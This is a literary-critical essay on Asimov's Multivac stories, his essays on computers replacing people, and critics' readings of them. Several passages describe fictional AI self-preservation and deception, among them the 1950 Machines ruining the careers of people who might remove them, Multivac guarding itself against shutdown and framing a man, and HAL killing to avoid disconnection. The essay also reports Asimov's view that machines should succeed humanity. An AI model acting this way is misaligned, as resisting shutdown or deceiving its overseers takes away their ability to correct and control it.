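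In "Potential" (February 1983), Multivac searches human genes for the potential for telepathy. Bakst's Multivac had balked at a problem of this kind because of the number of combinations, but this one names Roland, a boy who works as a gardener. Two scientists examine him and find no telepathy. According to Read Me a Story, Ink's *Potential*, the scientists, his parents and his employer are wrong to believe he is good only for gardening. He has a different and more dangerous gift, which he hides. Multivac decides only where people should look, and the scientists fail to see that it was right about the boy being unusual.

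### Whether machines should replace people

In *Nightfall Two*, Asimov considered whether a story's views are its author's and answered "Not necessarily", adding "but usually". He also said he tried to let opposing characters argue their own cases honestly. So neither Noreen nor Bakst can simply be taken to speak for him, and his essays and interviews are a better guide to his views.

Asimov's fullest statement is the essay "Should We Fear the Computer?", which he collected in *66 Essays on the Past, Present and Future* (Asimov, 1987) with other pieces he described as mostly quite recent. In it he separates the question of whether computers *should* replace human beings from whether they *will*.

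Asimov is surprisingly friendly to the idea of computers taking over. Mammals took over from reptiles, he says, and *Homo sapiens* took over from everything else, so he asks why robots with stronger bodies and better brains shouldn't take over from us. Perhaps, he suggests, the purpose of evolution's slow course was to produce a species intelligent enough to design its successor. He argues that people have treated one another, other species and the planet brutally, and can now destroy civilization. More intelligent machines "might very well prove more rational and humane", and he thinks we may need to fear that they won't come soon enough.

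Asimov presents this as what one might say in a misanthropic mood, and he hedges it with "perhaps". In an interview he dropped the hedge. He said he didn't think of robots as monsters that would destroy their creators, since the builders would know enough to include safeguards. He also said that once machines were intelligent enough to replace us, he thought they should.

This is close to "The Last Question", except that AC in the story has absorbed every human mind before it creates anything, while the successors in the essay get only their design from people.

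### Why he thought they wouldn't

Asimov then predicts that none of this will happen. His first reason is the complexity of the brain, which has ten billion nerve cells, each linked to between a hundred and a hundred thousand others and each far more complicated than a switch. People know exactly what a computer can do and how it does it, but nobody knows how an outfielder judges where a ball will come down, not even the outfielder. He argues that nobody can write a program for a process that nobody understands. He gives two examples of things that people did easily and computers couldn't do. They are recognising the letter A in any handwriting and recognising a voice over a bad telephone line, both of which phones can now do.

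By Asimov's own figures, a brain has at most about a quadrillion links. The Multivac of "All the Troubles of the World" has at least a quadrillion circuits. He would presumably reply that a circuit is much simpler than a nerve cell, but by 1958 he had already imagined a computer on that scale that behaved as if it were alive.

Asimov considers whether people could get round their ignorance by building a simple computer that learned, letting it help design a better one, and repeating the process until they had a machine that worked like a brain on principles they couldn't follow. Vincent Silver's company makes the Machines this way in "The Evitable Conflict". In the essay, Asimov expects people not to bother, and he compares thinking machines to vehicles. Engineers can build a machine that walks, but it is clumsy and expensive, and wheels work better. An artificial human brain would likewise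 take enormous effort and be a poor substitute for the brains that people already produce by the billion.

The comparison is a good argument against a computer that copies a human being, but a weak one against a computer that gets better at its own kind of work, as Multivac does. The people in the stories want more accurate answers and don't set out to build a mind, but in "Question" two technicians find Multivac asking who it is.

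### Angels and the plug

The last objection Asimov considers is that a series of self-improving computers might run out of control and enslave people before anyone noticed. He grants that this makes a dramatic plot and says he has used it himself, except that his runaway computers are "always benevolent" and "angels rather than demons".

Asimov's "always" is wrong. The Multivac of 1958 frames an innocent man, and Joe has Milton jailed and steals his bride. The description suits the Machines, AC and the Multivac of 1975, which Bakst destroys. But that Multivac is the best evidence that benevolence doesn't settle whether rule by computer is acceptable, because Eldred calls life under it slavery without denying that it means well. Asimov wrote that line and Noreen's whole case, yet in the essay he writes as if a kind master were a happy outcome.

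Asimov also doesn't expect real computers to get that far. He thinks people would see the danger long before it arrived and "pull the plug", and that they are so suspicious they will probably pull it even when there is no danger.

Joe and Ben, the technicians of 1955, behave like this, but hardly anyone in the later stories can. The Machines and Bakst's Multivac guard themselves against people who want to, and elsewhere people depend on the computer too much to do it. Atkins knows that his computer gives false answers, but when Roger suggests shutting it down, he says, "We can't do that, son."

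Asimov saw the same dependence in real life. In an interview clip that Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov Describes How AI Will Liberate Humans* (2025) dates to more than thirty years ago, he lists industry, the government, the tax collectors and aeroplanes as things that already depend on computers. His fiction, unlike his essay, takes seriously the problem that people can rely on a machine long before they have any reason to fear it, and that by then switching it off may do more damage than leaving it on.

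### Work, hobbies and Noreen

Most of what he said in public was about jobs. In 1982 the broadcaster Jim Lehrer asked him about robots replacing people, and he answered, "It's not that they kill them, but they kill their jobs." According to Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov Predicts the Future in 1982* (2024), he expected some people who lost old jobs to be unfit for the new ones, and thought society had to see them through the transition.

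Asimov gives more detail in "Work Changes Its Meaning", the essay that follows "Should We Fear the Computer?" in the 1987 book. He expects computers to create far more jobs than they destroy. He wants governments to retrain people, find work for those who can't retrain and, if necessary, support them, "for they are human beings". He also expects much of the human effort that goes into "running the world" to become unnecessary, and points out that callers hardly notice when hundreds of thousands of telephone workers go on strike.

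People will then have far more leisure, and he says that a third of the world will labour to amuse the other two thirds. Hobbies will matter more, which he welcomes because they release creativity. Bakst's 23 years of mathematical games sound like the life this essay recommends. Noreen's complaint that people under Multivac may choose only unimportant work is the obvious objection, and Asimov doesn't answer it there. He may have thought he didn't need to, because the people in his essay still build the computers, teach with them and decide what they are for, whereas the people in the 1975 story have lost those jobs too.

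Asimov recommended computers most warmly as a way to use libraries. He told the television journalist Bill Moyers in 1988 that every home would have a computer outlet linked to enormous libraries, where anyone could ask any question, "however silly it might seem to someone else". In Brain Pickings' *Isaac Asimov on Science and Creativity in Education* (2011), Moyers objects that machines dehumanize learning, and Asimov replies that the reverse is true. He thought it inhuman to make every child learn the same thing on the same day at the same speed. Elsewhere in the conversation, quoted by Brain Pickings (2014), he speaks of computers taking over work "that human beings shouldn't be doing in the first place". The nearest thing to this home outlet in the stories is Moore's in "Anniversary", which answers whatever he types and does not try to direct his life.

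### Who should govern

Asimov said much less about whether a computer should govern. The essay on fear comes closest, but in it he writes about machines that replace humanity rather than govern it.

Asimov did write about the problem that the Machines of 1950 had solved. In March 1985, at the request of the office of Senator Spark Matsunaga of Hawaii, he wrote "Unity", an essay on how rival states come to cooperate. He argues that people have faced the same choice since the first cities. Small free states fight one another. Large states keep the peace, but they drift towards despotism, because in a group too big to talk things over, the easiest course is to let one man decide and forbid further discussion. Nuclear weapons have made the first option deadly, he concludes, so the world must unite without war.

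At the end of *I, Robot*, Byerley and Calvin discuss the same choice, and Calvin is content to let the Machines make it. In "Unity", Asimov imagines the central authority as "a true United Nations", and his model for getting there is the thirteen American states, which joined together without fighting each other. Matsunaga wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to begin by sending people to Mars together, and Asimov heartily approved.

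## 1972 to 2026: how critics and writers on AI have read Multivac

Critics have written much more about Asimov's robots and galactic empire than about Multivac. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's long essay on Asimov, updated in October 2025, puts "The Dead Past" among his best short stories but mentions neither Multivac nor "The Last Question". Critics who discuss Multivac usually do so as part of a larger argument about how thinking machines develop or why people fear them. Some of these arguments fit the stories much better than others.

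Neil Goble published *Asimov Analyzed*, an early book-length study, in 1972. By then Asimov had published eleven of the sixteen Multivac stories, most recently "Key Item", in which Multivac wants somebody to say "please". He had not yet written the one in which it governs the world.

### Warrick and the idea of a development

Patricia Warrick (1925–2023), an American academic, turned her doctoral thesis into *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980). SF Encyclopedia's *Warrick, Patricia S* calls the book "impressively thorough" and says it concentrates on Asimov. According to *cybernetic science fiction*, a post on the blog xirdalium, the book covers more than 200 works from 1930 to 1977 and sorts them into closed, open and isolated systems. These terms come from physics, where an isolated system exchanges nothing with its surroundings, a closed one exchanges only energy, and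 an open one exchanges energy and matter.

Warrick gave Asimov a section headed "Isaac Asimov Develops the Genre". Author Wars' *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* lists it in the same chapter as "The Role of Consciousness". Later summaries credit her with the view that Multivac defined the science-fiction computer of its period. The title of her 1977 essay, "Ethical Evolving Artificial Intelligence", had already expressed her view of his machines. In 1984 she edited the anthology *Machines That Think* with Asimov and Martin H. Greenberg.

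The blogger at xirdalium fears that Warrick's book celebrates "a grand epistemological fallacy". A series of stories like Asimov's can seem to show a machine evolving when the author only needed a different machine for each plot.

Multivac's successors certainly evolve within "The Last Question", since each designs the next. If the whole series developed in the same way, Multivac would begin by answering questions and gradually start to act. Leaving out "The Dead Past", "Someday" and "It Is Coming", where its part is small or unclear, the stories divide like this:

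| | 1955 to 1959 | 1960s | 1975 to 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivac only answers, or refuses to | "Question", "Jokester", "Anniversary" | "The Machine That Won the War", "My Son, the Physicist", "Key Item" | "Point of View", "Potential" |
| Multivac also acts or decides | "Franchise", "The Last Question", "All the Troubles of the World" | none | "The Life and Times of Multivac", "True Love" |

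Pairing each of the five stories in the bottom row with each of the eight in the top row makes 40 pairs. If the development were steady, the story in which Multivac acts would be the later one in nearly every pair. It is later in 17, and a random order would give 20 on average. "Franchise" is a borderline case, because Multivac settles the election only by answering the question set by law. If "Franchise" is moved to the top row, the story in which Multivac acts is later in 20 of 36 pairs, where chance would give 18.

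Multivac's consciousness doesn't grow steadily either. The first Multivac, in "Question", already asks who it is. Ptak (2011), a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, called "Question" perhaps "the first great computer question". Multivac shows no sign of a mind in 1961, is joyful in 1968, and in 1983 is again a machine that sorts through genes.

The idea of an ethical evolution suits Asimov's robots much better than it suits Multivac, which never had a law to start from. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains that robots in the novels of the 1980s reason from the First Law to a "Zeroth Law" that requires them to protect the human race. Susan Calvin had reached nearly the same rule for the Machines in 1950.

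### Giant brains, anxiety and anticipation

*Science Fiction and Computing* (Ferro and Swedin, 2011), a collection of eighteen essays, includes two side by side on computers in science fiction. The opening one, "Technology's Other Storytellers" (Haigh, 2011), by the historian of technology Thomas Haigh, argues that science fiction is a kind of historical writing, because a story about the future records what people believed when the author wrote it. Haigh borrows a game from the critic John Clute, in which the reader ignores the date a story gives and guesses its "real decade" from the characters' attitudes. "The Last Question" is easy to date this way, because in a scene set more than a thousand years from now, a father explains the stars to his daughters and their mother sends them to bed.

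Haigh puts Multivac among the "giant brains" of the period. He says writers made their computers look like real ones but let them become intelligent by accident as they grew more complex. He finds this odd, because in the same writers' stories people got atomic power and space drives by doing research. Othman's explanation of the 1958 Multivac and Nemerson's in "Key Item" both fit this pattern closely. "True Love" doesn't, because Milton deliberately makes Joe more like a person.

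Haigh also says that Multivac "comes eventually to rule the world". It does so in "The Life and Times of Multivac" (January 1975), but six months later, in "Point of View", it is back among technicians who can't trust its answers. Haigh refers readers to the collection *Robot Dreams* (1986), whose five Multivac stories never show the computer ruling anything on Earth. The collection omits both "The Life and Times of Multivac" and "All the Troubles of the World".

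He also complains, more broadly, that computers in science fiction hardly touched ordinary people's lives until the 1980s. That is too sweeping, since Asimov let everybody consult Multivac from a booth in a 1958 story and put an outlet in a private house in a 1959 one. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which has its own chapter in the collection, is an even earlier exception. In it, home computers connected to a common store of knowledge start answering every question anybody asks, including how to commit crimes.

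Chris Pak's essay, which follows Haigh's, is titled "Computers in Science Fiction: Anxiety and Anticipation". Both words apply to Multivac, but most of the anxiety in these stories is about the computer being destroyed or failing. Othman faints because somebody may destroy it, Weaver panics because it has gone quiet, and Atkins dreads its mistakes. Characters don't fear what a Multivac that is working perfectly is doing to them until 1975, and even then the Congress is stunned when it stops. The anticipation comes from people who know little about the machine, such as the cheering crowds of 1961 and the people queuing at the booths in 1958.

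### Was Multivac the ancestor of HAL?

In his *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, Don D'Ammassa calls Multivac the direct ancestor of HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). According to Garfinkel (1997) in *Wired*, HAL has two duties, to protect the passengers and to ensure that a secret mission succeeds. It kills most of the crew, and when the survivor disconnects it, it pleads with him to stop.

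The Multivac of 1958 is the most likely ancestor of HAL. Like HAL, it has the job of protecting people, but deceives them and puts them in danger. But HAL kills to avoid disconnection, while Multivac tricks a boy into trying to burn out its circuits. The Machines of 1950 are closer to HAL in this respect, because they quietly ruin the careers of people who might remove them.

HAL also makes errors. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, discusses its responsibility for the deaths, and the article includes a description of HAL going wrong and denying it, "like a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms". Multivac gives false answers without knowing it in "Point of View", and Bakst walks up to it and pulls it apart in "The Life and Times of Multivac". Both stories came out seven years after *2001*, so they can't have influenced HAL. The 1978 film of "All the Troubles of the World"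 resembles HAL's death scene more than Asimov's text does, because Multivac keeps speaking until its tapes stop. If there was any influence in that case, it probably ran from HAL to Multivac.

Clarke also had a closer model in his own story "Into the Comet" (1960). As Haigh describes it, a spaceship's room-sized computer breaks down, and the crew cannot work out the way home. A reporter who learned traditional methods from his Japanese grandfather equips everyone with an abacus, and they share the calculation. Clarke knew Asimov and very likely knew Multivac, but resemblance alone cannot prove that Multivac was a "direct ancestor."

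### Oracle and nanny

Aaron Jaffe, a literary scholar, writes in *There Is Yet Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, a chapter of his book *Spoiler Alert* (2019), that Multivac combines an enormous collection of information about the past with "oracle-like analysis" and prediction of the future. He contrasts it with two familiar types, the humanoid robot and the "glorified space nanny", a spaceship's computer that steers and keeps the passengers alive. Some summaries wrongly say that he describes Multivac as both an "oracle" and a "nanny". HAL is a computer of the nanny type, so Jaffe's contrast also counts against D'Ammassa. Jaffe does not offer the two words as a theory of how to control AI, and he says he finds the term "artificial intelligence" unhelpful.

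Jaffe overlooks the Microvac, one of Multivac's successors in "The Last Question." It steers the ship carrying Jerrodd's family, and he uses it to calm his daughters, so it does act as a space nanny.

If an oracle is a machine that only answers questions, eight of the thirteen stories in the table have one. An oracle can still do harm, as in "Jokester", where a truthful answer ends laughter. The 1958 story, "All the Troubles of the World", is hard to classify because its Multivac acts through the answers it gives.

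The 1975 Multivac is a nanny in the everyday sense. It feeds people, watches them and stops them from doing what it thinks will make them unhappy. Machines of this kind appeared in fiction before Asimov began writing. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) begins its history with Jonathan Swift's engine of 1726, which was supposed to let the most ignorant person write books of philosophy, and includes E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). Forster's people live underground in separate rooms, depend on one machine for everything and die when it fails. Asimov's survivors are just as dependent, but one of them deliberately breaks the machine while it is still feeding them.

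Franklin also discusses the 1930s stories of John W. Campbell, who later became Asimov's editor. In one of these, "The Machine" (1935), a machine that has supplied everybody's needs leaves Earth so that people will learn to look after themselves. Campbell's machine reaches Noreen's conclusion by itself, whereas Multivac can't understand why anybody would hold it.

Jaffe is mainly interested in authorship, and reads Multivac as a stand-in for the author. For him, "The Last Question" ends at the point when an all-knowing author has no readers left. This explains well why the answer has to be a demonstration. But Jaffe doesn't consider that the author may contain its audience, since every human mind has merged with AC by then. He also says the story ends ten million times further in the future than H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. That is about right for the year 802,701, when most of the novel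 takes place, but the factor is about 330,000 for its final beach scene, some thirty million years ahead.

Jaffe also considers two candidates for a real Multivac, Google and WolframAlpha. Google ranks a page by how many well-linked pages link to it, so he thinks it is good at finding what people have already found. WolframAlpha, which calculates its answers from data that experts have checked, seems to him closer to Multivac. When he typed in the question about decreasing the entropy of the universe, it gave Multivac's reply about insufficient data. He concludes that its programmers had read the story.

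### Multivac in writing about AI

That programmed joke is the clearest trace of Multivac in a real system, but it shows affection for a story rather than an influence on the design. Most writing about AI that draws on Asimov uses his robots. *Revisiting Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, from the American Museum of Natural History, credits the robot story "Runaround" (1942) with inspiring leading thinkers in robotics and AI. *A Question of Responsibility*, in *AI Magazine*, also uses the Three Laws. The laws are probably more useful to engineers than Multivac is, because engineers can test a rule and find where it fails, and Multivac has no rules to test.

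The mentions of Multivac itself are brief. In an essay on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, which focuses on technological threats to human survival, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer makes fun of the computer's name in "The Last Question" and notes that it became God. Strictly, the computer that makes the light at the end of the story is AC, the last of Multivac's successors.

You On AI Encyclopedia's *Multivac*, an unsigned and undated web entry, makes the most direct comparison with current AI. It treats the large systems that now answer questions for whole populations as Multivac's descendants, and uses "The Last Question" as its main example. It identifies the urgent problem as what to ask a machine that can answer anything, but that is the subject of "Jokester", in which a few Grand Masters do nothing but ask Multivac questions. The entry also calls Multivac "room-sized", although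 in the stories technicians walk its half-mile corridors. None of these pieces is evidence that Multivac has shaped research on AI or its safety.

The Deseret News magazine article of March 2026 takes Asimov's central computers more seriously, but it discusses the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" instead of Multivac. Its writer lists software that screens job applicants, manages supply chains and sets grocery prices and rents, and argues that people trade a little control for convenience each time. Computers may not run the economy, the writer says, "but it could no longer run without them." That description fits the faulty Multivac of "Point of View", which Atkins can't switch off, better than it fits the Machines, which do run their economy.
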